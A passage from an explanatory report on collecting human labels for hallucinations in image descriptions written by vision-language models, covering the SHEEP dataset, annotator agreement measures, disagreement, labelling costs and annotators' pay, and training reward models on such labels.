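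For the second sample, also of 9,200 answers, the researchers first had Gemma 3, one of the five VLMs, label all the available answers. They took every answer it labelled as having a miscount or misread text, then balanced the other types as well as they could. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, a 2026 paper on text-only models, used a cruder filter. It picked answers that shared the fewest words with a correct answer written by a person, which raised the share of hallucinations to about 35%.

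Preselection is only as good as the model that does it. Gemma 3 flagged many answers in which SHEEP's annotators found no errors, and it missed many errors that they found in the random sample. A test set chosen this way contains too few of the errors that the selecting model misses, so a detector that misses the same kinds of errors will score too high on it.

Annotators also can't estimate the error rate from a preselected sample unless they check some of the outputs left out of it. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 captions, and annotators find errors in 40% of the flagged captions they read and 5% of the unflagged ones. The estimated error rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%, and a third of the errors are in captions the model did not flag.

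For the third sample, fluent writers answered 100 questions in each language, making one deliberate mistake per answer. The collection page showed them a running count of the error types so that they could keep the numbers even. The researchers then machine-translated each answer into the other three languages. They had to correct the translations by hand because one of the translation models tended to drop everything after the first sentence.

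### Who labels, and how many times

The SHEEP team recruited 12 annotators per language, mostly European university students with native or near-native proficiency. One French annotator dropped out. After practice items and a briefing, each annotator labelled about 1,250 items over a month. They could ask questions in a shared document while they worked, which also let the team spot gaps in the guidelines.

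Gunjal and colleagues instead required their ten annotators to get at least 85% of the example tasks right in a training course before labelling. Saito and colleagues tried out five annotators on 100 images, read all their labels and gave no more work to those who fell short. They then checked each batch of about 200 images and sent poor ones back. Such checks screen out people who are careless or have misread the instructions, but they can't supply knowledge that nobody on the team has, such as how to read an endoscopy image.

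Collecting several labels per item helps protect against annotators' slips. If each annotator is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three annotators is right 94% of the time, but costs three times as much as a single label. Mistakes are often not independent. For example, if a reflection in a window looks like a second person, all three annotators may count two people.

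When comparing systems on a fixed budget, labelling more items can help more than collecting extra labels per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) studied ratings of machine translation and found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, a 2026 paper on toxicity and safety ratings, instead supports using more raters per item. When its analysis tracked each rater's habits across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. People disagree more about toxicity than about what an image shows, so few image projects would need that many. But a project with one label per item can't measure agreement. A reasonable compromise is to collect one label for most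 items and three or more for a random subset.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who label at random will sometimes agree, so researchers usually correct for chance:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of cases in which the annotators gave the same label, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) is a version for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa is a version for more. Krippendorff's alpha (α) can also be used when some labels are missing, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains. For all three measures, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means annotators disagree systematically.

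Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 sentences as wrong, and five of those sentences are the same. They agree on these five and on the 85 that neither marked, so $P_o$ is 90%. But two people who each mark a random tenth of the sentences would agree 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, much lower than the raw agreement of 90%.

The result depends on how $P_e$ is defined. To measure agreement on whether an answer contains any error, the SHEEP researchers used a "free-marginal" alpha, which assumes that chance would pick each label equally often. With two labels, $P_e$ is then one half and alpha is $2P_o - 1$. The two annotators in the example would score 0.80 instead of 0.44. The researchers had good reason to use this version, since their three samples contain errors at different rates and the usual correction would have lowered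 agreement scores more in some than in others. But it makes their figures, if anything, higher than the usual alpha.

| Agreement in SHEEP | Random | Preselected by a model | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error in the answer (free-marginal α) | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| The same, as the share of pairs that agree | 70.5% | 73% | 78.5% |
| Type of error (usual α) | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Type, where all annotators saw an error (usual α) | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

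When one of three annotators disagrees with the other two, two of the three pairs disagree. If 29.5% of pairs disagreed in the random sample, the annotators must have split on about 44% of the answers. The disagreement was only over whether an answer contained any error. Even in the human-written sample, where every answer was supposed to contain a mistake, they split on about 32%.

Agreement also varied with the model that wrote the answers, from 0.30 for Qwen3-VL to 0.50 for Gemma 3, and with the language, from 0.32 for French to 0.50 for Chinese. Each language had its own group of annotators, who labelled answers from all five models, so the choice of annotators could explain the differences between languages but not those between models.

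Text-only projects often report much better agreement, but some gave annotators an easier task. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), two annotators compared short answers with a reference answer and agreed on 90% of them, for a kappa of 0.81. An annotator who has a photograph instead of a reference answer first has to work out what the photograph shows. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), trained annotators saw the original text next to a version with an error edited into it, and kappa averaged 0.83.

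In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic dataset, one expert labelled each item and a reviewer then checked the labels. The reported kappa of 0.92 measures agreement between the expert and the reviewer. A reviewer who sees a proposed label may accept it without finding the same error independently. A kappa obtained this way is useful evidence that the labels are acceptable, but it isn't directly comparable with SHEEP's figures.

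### How much of the text is wrong?

For spans, the usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the amount of text that both annotators marked divided by the amount that either marked. It is 1 if the marks are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

One of SHEEP's questions asks in French what the black sheep is doing. MiniCPM-V 4.5 answered in 168 characters that it was grazing, with its head down, on the green lawn around it. All three annotators marked an invention, but they marked different amounts of text:

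| Annotator | Marked text, translated | Characters in French |
|---|---|---|
| First | "black sheep", "grazing on the grass", "you can see its head tilted down", "it is busy grazing" | 90 |
| Second | from "black sheep" to the end of the sentence, and from "head" to "busy grazing" | 111 |
| Third | the whole answer | 168 |

The first two annotators both marked 74 characters, out of 127 marked by at least one of them, so their IoU is 74/127, or 0.58. The third marked all 168 characters, so the other two IoUs are 90/168 = 0.54 and 111/168 = 0.66. The mean is 0.59, even though all three annotators agreed that there was an error and what type it was. The rule about the smallest edit doesn't help much here, because no small edit can correct a description of a sheep that isn't there. A more specific rule would help, such as marking an invented object only where the answer first names it.

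Across the preselected sample, the mean IoU between annotators' marks was 0.42, or 0.31 when the types also had to match. Some of the disagreement was about the image, and some was only about how much text to mark. *Mycelium*, a 2026 paper on text-only answers, identified 376 cases in which one annotator's marks lay entirely inside the text that the others had marked. The IoU in those cases averaged about 0.50.

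Other measures give partial credit when boundaries differ. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), whose annotators often disagreed on exact boundaries, measured how much of each span the other set of marks covered. More lenient measures are easy to exploit. *Mycelium* tested one that gave a perfect score to a prediction of a single character inside each span, although the IoU was only 0.03. Reporting a lenient measure together with IoU shows whether annotators marked different errors or marked the same errors with different boundaries.

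### Why annotators disagree

A low agreement figure doesn't tell a team what to fix. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from psychology and survey research that splits a label into parts:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

$Y_{ijt}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu_j$ is the true label. The other terms are errors: $\beta_j$ comes from the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ from the annotator's lasting tendencies, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ from momentary lapses. An annotator with no medical training may get the same medical claim wrong every time, while a tired annotator may say that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is and deny it the next day. We can distinguish lasting tendencies from lapses only by having the same annotator label the same item more than once.

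For image descriptions, a team mostly needs to know whether it is dealing with carelessness, vague guidelines or real disagreement.

| Cause | How it shows in the data | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Errors on easy items; an annotator contradicts an earlier label; one person disagrees with everyone | Qualification test, repeated items, audits, majority vote |
| Vague guidelines | Annotators are consistent, but split over one kind of claim, such as guessed locations | Pilot, a new rule, relabelling the affected items |
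| Real disagreement | The split remains under a clear rule, and both sides can give a good reason | Keeping every label |

Comparing annotators in pairs is an easy first step in finding out why agreement is low. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) had five people look for arguments with an unstated part. Agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 between batches, even though the task and guidelines stayed the same. It varied because three annotators agreed well with one another, with pairwise kappas up to 0.80, while the other two agreed less with the group. If every pair had scored poorly, the guidelines or the task would have been the more likely cause.

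When guidelines are vague, even careful annotators can produce labels that look careless. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* describes how a team entering a text-only detection contest relabelled some of the organisers' data. The members' average IoU with the official labels was 0.43, and the best member reached 0.48, while the team's best software reached 0.57. The team suspected that it had lacked the organisers' reference texts and had followed different labelling rules. A majority vote doesn't fix vague guidelines, because it only records the annotators' most common reading of them.

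SHEEP has an ambiguity of this kind. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* found that annotators were inconsistent in how they treated true additions to a false statement. For example, an answer might call the grey cat in the kitchen a Siamese and add that Siamese cats are talkative. The addition is true of Siamese cats but doesn't belong in the description. An annotator following the rule about facts the image can't confirm would mark the addition, but one following the rule about the smallest edit might mark only "Siamese". The SHEEP team ran pilot experiments, but a pilot can't reveal every such case. A worked example in the guidelines could show which rule takes priority.

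Researchers can distinguish real disagreement from labelling errors by asking annotators for their reasons. *EVADE* (2025) describes how this was done for VariErr, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explained their labels, and each explanation was then checked in a second round to see whether it supported its label. A label with no valid explanation is probably an error. If two different labels both have valid explanations, a team should keep both. With images, an annotator could also point to the part of the photograph that supports the label.

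How much disagreement reflects real differences of opinion, rather than error, depends on the task. In two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot answers, annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). Counting the mugs on a table is less a matter of taste, so carelessness probably explains a larger share of disagreements in image work. But people can also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), five annotators judged whether a reference text supported each output, and often did not reach a consensus.

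The evidence from SHEEP is mixed on whether disagreements between annotators are just slips. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* reports that 80 to 86% of the characters marked by anyone were marked by only one of three annotators. Software could hardly predict these lone marks if they were all slips. But when the team had five VLMs mark the same answers, the average number of annotators who had marked a character rose from 0.11 where no model flagged it to 0.45 where one did and 2.07 where all five did. Part of the disagreement therefore follows a pattern, such as how clear the error is. However, weighting those averages by the number of characters shows that about 45% of all the annotators' marks fell on text that none of the models flagged. These marks could be errors that the models missed or mistakes by the annotators, and the only way to find out is to check the images again.

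### Settling disagreements or keeping them

In adjudication, a more trusted person makes the final decision. Saito and colleagues gave their most reliable annotators more weight in the vote and settled ambiguous cases themselves. They also reviewed every sentence that one trusted annotator or any two annotators had called incorrect. One trusted annotator's objection was enough to prompt a review because annotators find it harder to detect a hallucination reliably than to recognise a correct sentence.

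They then audited 539 sentences from 100 images and found that 97% of the labels were right. This is a good result, but it could still hide many missed hallucinations. About 16% of the sentences in the whole set are wrong, which would be about 87 of the 539, and the audit found about 16 bad labels. If most of those were overlooked hallucinations, the final labels would still miss perhaps one in six. An audit of rare errors should therefore report separately how many sentences labelled correct were wrong and how many labelled wrong were correct. It is also better if the auditor can't see the existing label.

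The alternative to adjudication is to publish every annotator's marks. SHEEP gives each character a probability equal to the share of annotators who marked it, usually one third, two thirds or one. In the answer about the black sheep, 74 characters have a probability of one, 53 have two thirds and 41 have one third. Users can take only the 127 characters that at least two people marked if they want well-supported labels, or all 168 if they would rather check too much than too little.

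The choice of cutoff greatly affects both detector scores and how often captioners appear to hallucinate, so an error rate from several annotators means little without the rule for combining their labels. A detector that marked exactly the same text as the first annotator would have an IoU of 0.71 with the majority's marks but 0.54 with the marks of all three combined. *SKstars at SHROOM* reports that 74.7% of the English training answers contain a hallucination under the loosest rule, which requires only one annotator's mark. Yet a single annotator looking at a VLM's answer most often marked nothing.

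A team reporting on a medical image will want a final answer and should pay for adjudication. Probabilities keep more information for training or testing a detector, since a detector can learn from them to be less confident about doubtful spans. A team can use both if it measures agreement and saves the original labels before anyone adjudicates.

### Can errors written by people outlast the models?

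Labels become less useful as models change. Gunjal and colleagues' annotators marked the mistakes of InstructBLIP, which few people use now, and a detector that finds those mistakes may do worse on a newer model's subtler ones. The SHEEP researchers propose human-written errors as a more durable test. Their writers were not allowed to use a language model, but they imitated the style of one, sometimes by praising the user's question.

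Writers can supply as many miscounts or misread signs as a test needs, and annotators agreed more on the human-written answers than on any single model's answers. Detectors' scores on the human-written answers also correlated fairly well with their scores on model answers. Ten VLMs judged answers from every source in four languages, giving 40 scores per source. Scores on the human-written answers had a correlation of between 0.71 and 0.92 with scores on each model's answers (1 would be a perfect linear match). Scores on Gemma 3's answers had a correlation of only 0.70 to 0.77 with scores on the other four models' answers.

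A simple text classifier could often tell human-written answers from the models' answers, but it could pick out Qwen3-VL's answers about as easily. A test built on one model's outputs therefore has a recognisable style too, so this drawback isn't specific to human-written answers.

Some of the higher agreement, though, comes from the instructions. Writers had to include one type of mistake per answer and make sure it could be found from the image without a web search. Real captions can contain several errors, or none, or one that depends on a blurred detail in the background. The human-written errors were also easier for software to label. Gemma 3's label matched at least one annotator's on 66% of the human-written answers, but on only 46 to 57% of the model-written ones, depending on the model. A detector's score on such a test is therefore likely to overestimate its performance on real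 captions.

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the entries to a contest run on SHEEP to check whether the test puts detectors in the right order. It ranked the teams separately on the human-written, preselected and random answers, then computed rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order. The rankings on human-written and preselected answers were very similar, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.97. Between human-written and random answers, the correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.91. In English, the preselected sample predicted the order on random answers better than the human-written one did on all three of the contest's measures. Annotators agreed least on the random answers, so noise in the labels may explain some of the gap. But random answers are the closest of the three to what a detector would face in use.

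Early evidence also suggests that the match depends on the model. The correlation was 0.92 with LLaVA-NeXT, from 2024, and 0.71 with Qwen3-VL, from 2025. Annotators also agreed least on Qwen3-VL's answers. MiniCPM-V 4.5, also from 2025, had a correlation of 0.87, so age alone doesn't explain the difference. Still, writers can only include mistakes they have seen or can imagine, and nobody can yet say whether today's deliberate mistakes will resemble those made by models in 2028.

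A fixed set of human-written errors is most useful for comparing detectors over several years, as long as its labels stay private so that nobody can train on them. It can't show how often a captioner makes mistakes, because the writers chose how many errors to include. To measure that rate and find new kinds of error, a team needs annotators to label a fresh random sample whenever the captioner changes. The sample can be small if errors are common, but it has to grow as they become rare.

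## What human labelling costs

A team that labels a fresh sample for every new captioner has a recurring cost, which depends mostly on what the team wants to learn. Measuring an ordinary captioner's error rate can cost a few hundred euros, while getting good evidence that a medical model almost never makes mistakes can cost hundreds of thousands.

### From minutes to a budget

The cost of labelling one item is

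$$\text{cost per item} = \frac{\text{minutes per label}}{60} \times \text{hourly wage} \times \text{labels per item} + \text{review}$$

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* reports that SHEEP's annotators earned about €15 an hour. Three annotators labelled each of the 20,000 items, for a total of 60,000 judgements. They worked at their own pace, but assuming two minutes per judgement, each judgement cost €0.50, each item €1.50 and the whole dataset €30,000. Each annotator would have worked about 42 hours over the month and earned €625. That is plausible for a student, but one minute or four minutes per judgement would also be plausible, and would put the total at €15,000 or €60,000. A team planning its own budget should therefore time a few annotators on a pilot batch.

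The €30,000 leaves out the researchers' own time on guidelines, pilots, translations and the labelling website.

It also excludes any review to settle disagreements, such as the splits on about 44% of answers in the random sample. If a senior annotator on €30 an hour had spent three minutes on each split, review would have added 0.44 × €1.50 = €0.66 per item, bringing the cost to €2.16.

Simpler tasks cost much less. *ACT as Human* (2025) prices the human sorting of one small photograph into one of ten classes at \$0.08. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), having three crowd workers label the opinions in a short text cost £0.41 in total. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), workers on the crowd platform Prolific checked 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech for \$416, or about 8 cents each. The study's breakdown of payments implies 26 hours at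 £9 an hour, or about 19 seconds a comment. At that speed SHEEP would have cost under €5,000, but nobody can compare a paragraph with a photograph that fast. Prolific's fee added a third to the wages, so a team using such a platform should put the full price into the formula, not just the wage.

Cheaper human labels can be less accurate. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators decided whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who called themselves experts in English cost \$41 per 100 examples and local students cost \$69, but the students were more accurate, at 80.8%. The researchers call the \$41 a nominal cost and warn that poor vetting of crowd workers wastes money. Models are cheaper than either group, at one or two cents per comparison of two answers in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026).

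### The price of finding an error

A team that needs examples of hallucinations, for instance to train a detector, cares less about the cost per item than about

$$\text{cost per error found} = \frac{\text{cost per item}}{\text{error rate} \times \text{share of errors caught}}$$

If an item costs €1.50, 10% of items contain an error and annotators catch 80% of those, each error found costs €1.50/0.08 = €18.75.

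Each error costs more to find when the captioner is better. Saito and colleagues measured errors in 26.6% of sentences from ShareGPT and 6.5% from the newer GPT-5, so annotators read about four sentences per error with ShareGPT and fifteen with GPT-5. These rates count only the errors that annotators and reviewers found, so they need no adjustment for missed ones. If each sentence gets three 30-second labels at €15 an hour, labelling it costs 37.5 cents, and finding an error costs €1.41 with ShareGPT and €5.77 with GPT-5.

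The real increase may be larger, because GPT-5's captions were also shorter, with 4.5 labelled sentences per image compared with 8.8 for ShareGPT. An average ShareGPT caption contained more than two wrong sentences, while annotators had to check an average of 3.4 GPT-5 captions to find one. If annotators spend most of their time studying the photograph rather than reading, finding an error from GPT-5 takes about eight times as long as finding one from ShareGPT, not four. Errors from stronger captioners also tend to be subtler, so a less careful process would probably catch a smaller share of them.

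Collecting fewer labels per sentence makes each error cheaper to find. If one annotator working alone catches 70% of the errors that Saito and colleagues' process caught, labelling a sentence costs 12.5 cents and finding an error from GPT-5 costs €2.75, less than half the price with three labels. A team collecting training examples might accept the missed errors and read more captions, but a team measuring an error rate would report 4.6% instead of 6.5% unless it knew what share its annotators missed and corrected for it.

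Measuring a rate of this size is cheap. If the true rate is 6.5%, labelling 1,000 randomly chosen sentences from different captions gives an estimate that is usually within 1.5 percentage points of it. Labelling each sentence three times costs €375 in total.

### Showing that errors are rare

The bill grows when a team wants to show that a captioner almost never makes a certain mistake. Suppose annotators check $n$ random items and find no errors. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $p$, the team needs that chance to be at most 5%:

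$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, annotators have to check about 3,000 items without finding an error. For 0.01%, they have to check 30,000. At SHEEP's assumed €1.50 per item, that is €4,500 and €45,000, so confirming a tenfold lower error rate costs ten times as much.

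These are minimum sizes, and a captioner that meets the standard can easily fail the test. A captioner with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 items. To pass four times out of five, it would need a true rate of about one error in 13,000 items. A team can instead plan from the start to sample about 4,750 items and allow one error. But it can't start with 3,000, find an error and keep adding items until the result looks good, because that raises the chance of passing a bad captioner.

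The rule also assumes that annotators catch every error. If they catch 80%, the team needs 3,750 clean items instead of 3,000. Annotators who wrongly flag 1% of correct items would also raise about 30 false alarms in a sample of 3,000, and someone would have to review each one before the team could report that it found no errors.

A team also cannot save money by counting ten sentences from each of 300 captions as 3,000 items. Errors tend to occur together in sentences about the same photograph, so these sentences provide less evidence than sentences about different photographs. The result applies only to the kind of input in the sample, so photographs taken by blind users, which are often blurred or badly framed, would need a separate sample of 3,000 items.

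### Video, specialists and languages

Video takes longer to check, specialists charge more, and each new language needs its own annotators. Their effects on cost multiply. The table assumes three labels per item, a specialist wage of €150 an hour, and annotators who watch a three-minute video twice and then spend two minutes labelling it.

| Item and annotators | Minutes per label | Hourly wage | Cost per item | Cost of 3,000 items |
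|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, general annotators | 2 | €15 | €1.50 | €4,500 |
| Video, general annotators | 8 | €15 | €6 | €18,000 |
| Medical image, specialists | 2 | €150 | €15 | €45,000 |
| Medical video, specialists | 8 | €150 | €60 | €180,000 |
| Medical video in four languages, specialists | 8 | €150 | €240 | €720,000 |

In the last row, the team labels 3,000 items in each language. SHEEP had a separate group of annotators for each of its four languages, so each language would have cost about €7,500, as would adding a fifth.

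A team can save money by using specialists only for claims that general annotators can't settle. Suppose general annotators can settle 80% of the claims about medical images, such as whether the report names the right side of the picture. If specialists label the rest, the cost per item falls from €15 to €1.50 + 0.2 × €15 = €4.50. This works only if general annotators can tell which claims they can't settle.

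Labelling is limited by the number of specialists as well as by money. In the study of opinions in short texts, experts needed several hours just to refine existing labels, and the researchers concluded that labelling from scratch would be hard to scale because of experts' limited availability. Crowd workers finished each of that study's labelling rounds within two days.

### What annotators earn and what clients pay

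Hourly pay for labelling varies enormously. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found a median of \$15. At the other end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers \$400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays rates that Bloomberg found in recruiters' advertisements in October 2026:

| Annotators | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers in the TikTok study | £9 |
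| SHEEP's annotators, mostly students | about €15 |
| US data workers (median) | \$15 |
| Software engineers (advertised) | up to \$120 |
| Condensed matter physicists (advertised) | \$170 |
| Civil rights lawyers (advertised) | up to \$400 |

Demand has shifted towards the lower half of this table. PYMNTS reports that specialists now make up 30% of participants on Prolific. Most of these specialists do not check image captions, but a team that wants a doctor to check medical reports has to compete with developers who pay these rates.

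Advertised rates are a poor guide to typical earnings. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, which hires professionals to train and test AI models, pays 30,000 contractors more than \$4 million a day. That is about \$133 each, or 20 minutes of work at the top rate of \$400 an hour. Most contractors must earn far less than that rate, work short days, or both.

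Clients pay more than the contractors receive. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at \$614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025, with about 91% from companies that make foundation models (large general-purpose models). A Chinese-language summary of the same report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* by 茄子 (2026), adds that about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors. At that rate, a specialist who earns \$100 an hour costs the client about \$150. The same markup would raise the last figure in the table of worked budgets above from €720,000 to more than €1 million.

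The published figures are reasonably consistent. Mercor's revenue in June 2026 was equivalent to \$2 billion a year, and \$4 million a day is \$1.46 billion a year, or 73% of that revenue. By the end of October, the research firm Sacra estimated Mercor's annualised revenue at \$3 billion. In November, Mercor announced that investors had valued it at \$20 billion.

Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030. If it still sold the same hours of work in 2030, a 56% margin would mean that clients paid about \$227 for every \$100 contractors earned. But Mercor expects its mix of business to change, and products such as simulated offices for training AI agents need less human labour per dollar of revenue. The forecast is therefore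 weak evidence that an hour of labelling will become more expensive.

### Does human data cost more than computing?

The growth of these companies has led to a claim that developers of leading models spend more on human data than on computing power for training. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up the estimated 2024 revenues of labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. The total was 3.1 times the cost of training leading models from the same year, including GPT-4o, Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1-405B.

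As Zhu and Kang acknowledge, the comparison counts only the compute for each model's final training run. Developers also run many experiments, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of the roughly \$5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. If the companies in Zhu and Kang's comparison had similar shares, labelling cost 0.30 (3.1 × 0.096) to 0.70 (3.1 × 0.226) times as much as research compute.

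The labelling total in this comparison could be too high, because labelling companies have customers besides the developers of those models, or too low, because developers may also employ annotators directly.

Zhu and Kang's second finding, that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, is harder to accept. They attribute the growth largely to Mercor, but Mercor ended 2024 with annualised revenue of only \$35 million by Sacra's estimate, while Scale AI took in about \$870 million that year. Growth at Mercor could hardly have multiplied the total by 88. The 88-fold figure may be an average of the companies' growth rates, in which a tiny start-up counts as much as Scale AI. Zhu and Kang do not expect such rates to continue.

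They also give two case studies. MiniMax trained its M1 model on about 140,000 selected examples with \$500,000 of compute. At an assumed \$100 per example, human labels would have cost \$14 million, 28 times as much. But MiniMax may not have paid people to label the examples at all. Even if it had, \$14 million is a tenth of the \$141 million that Denain and Wu report for MiniMax's research compute over a year. The other case is SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries. It used \$360 of compute and 600 examples, which would cost \$60,000 to label at the same assumed price.

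The largest developers also spend more on compute than on training data, according to more recent figures. OpenAI spent about \$19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit \$34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Data Factory*, the head of Labelbox says that every leading Western developer spends more than \$1 billion a year on training data. He sells such data and has a reason to make the market sound large, but \$1 billion would be only about 5% of OpenAI's research and development spending. Investors and insiders quoted in *Feeding the machine* put the total spent on data at over \$10 billion a year, mostly from about five companies. At \$2 billion each, that would still be only about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research and development.

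Anthropic spent \$8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows \$8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). Mercor's revenue from all its customers over the same six months was 7% of that. The comparison isn't exact, because Mercor has several competitors and Anthropic's figure probably includes the cost of answering users' requests. The gap may grow, since Anthropic plans to spend up to \$567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to \$567 billion on compute*). Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) puts its compute commitments at roughly \$800 billion.

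For a small team that adapts an existing model, human labels cost far more than compute. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) quotes \$0.50 to \$1.00 for a human label. Its researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a processor that rents for \$1.75 an hour. Labels for those examples would cost \$5,000 to \$10,000, thousands of times the price of the compute. (The paper gives the compute cost as \$0.00001 per example, but \$1.75 divided by 10,000 is \$0.000175.) Most hallucination projects resemble this case because someone else has already paid to train the captioner and the model behind the detector, so annotators' wages are likely to be the largest expense.

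*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that paying people to write all the text that models learn from would cost developers at least ten times as much as compute. Developers don't pay this, so the estimate supports an argument about fairness but doesn't describe current budgets.

### Rare, severe and harmful cases

For safety work, dangerous errors matter more than average ones. Suppose one caption in 10,000 gives a blind user the wrong dose of a medicine. At €1.50 per caption, having annotators check randomly chosen captions would cost €15,000 for each such error found, even if they missed none. If a detector flags 1% of captions and catches half of the dangerous ones, one flagged caption in 200 is dangerous, so checking only flagged captions would cost €300 for each dangerous one found.

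The detector saves money on finding examples, but not on showing that the system is safe, because half of the dangerous errors are among the captions it didn't flag. To show that fewer than one unflagged caption in 10,000 is dangerous, a team would still need to label 30,000 captions under the rule of three, at a cost of €45,000. It would also need annotators who can judge how serious an error is. An ordinary reader could spot a misread label, but judging how dangerous the mistake is may take a pharmacist.

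Some images can harm the people who check them. SHEEP avoided this problem by using harmless photographs. A company testing descriptions of violent or sexual images can't do that, so it should limit annotators' exposure and pay for psychological support. If annotators can look at such images for only half of each paid day, each label costs twice as much, even before paying for support.

Many data workers can't count on such support. In the American survey, only 23% of workers had health insurance from their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The report describes access to mental health benefits as limited or absent.

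The median of \$15 an hour also overstates what some of these workers earn. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for waiting. At \$15 an hour, someone who works the median 29 paid hours a week and waits another eight unpaid earns \$11.76 for each hour at the computer. A trade union and an advocacy group ran the survey, which covered only 160 people, so the exact percentages may not hold for data workers in general.

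High pay doesn't guarantee secure work either. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes professionals who earn \$150 an hour or more on Mercor, Surge, Outlier and similar platforms, which still treat them as expendable. By contrast, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), describes the business in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* as "a new category of work", with more than five million experts in the company's network getting paid for their knowledge. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors each day, which would be 0.6% of that network, so it can't be a steady job for most members.

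Poor conditions can also make the labels worse. More than half of the surveyed workers who had a target time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Cutting the time per label lowers the cost per item, but may not lower the cost per error found. In the earlier example, where 10% of items had an error, annotators caught 80% of the errors at a cost of €18.75 per error found. If the client halved the time and the share caught dropped to 35%, each error found would cost €21.43, and almost two-thirds of the errors would be missed.

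## Training a model on human labels of its errors

Labels are a better investment if a developer can use them to train the captioner as well as measure it. Gunjal, Yin and Bas tried this in 2023 with M-HalDetect, the first large set of human labels on detailed image descriptions. They had InstructBLIP write four descriptions of each of 4,000 COCO photographs, 16,000 in total. Prompts from InstructBLIP's own training data produced descriptions that were too alike, so the researchers added their own. Ten annotators marked the spans of each description as Accurate, Inaccurate, Analysis or Unsure. The paper gives no price, but if one annotator spent two minutes on each description at €15 an hour, the labels would have cost about €8,000.

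### A reward model for sentences

The researchers used 12,800 of the descriptions to train reward models and kept the other 3,200 for testing. Each reward model began as a copy of InstructBLIP, with the last layer, which normally picks the next word, replaced by one that picks a label. It reads the photograph and the description once and gives a probability for each label at the end of every sentence or span. One version had two labels, with Analysis counted as accurate, and the other had three. These are the shares of labels they got right:

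| Unit | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| Span | 83.9% | 77.2% |

The span versions needed someone to mark where each span ended, so only the sentence versions could score new descriptions. Their accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. If the share of wrong sentences matched the share of wrong text, 30%, a program that labeled every sentence accurate would be right 70% of the time.

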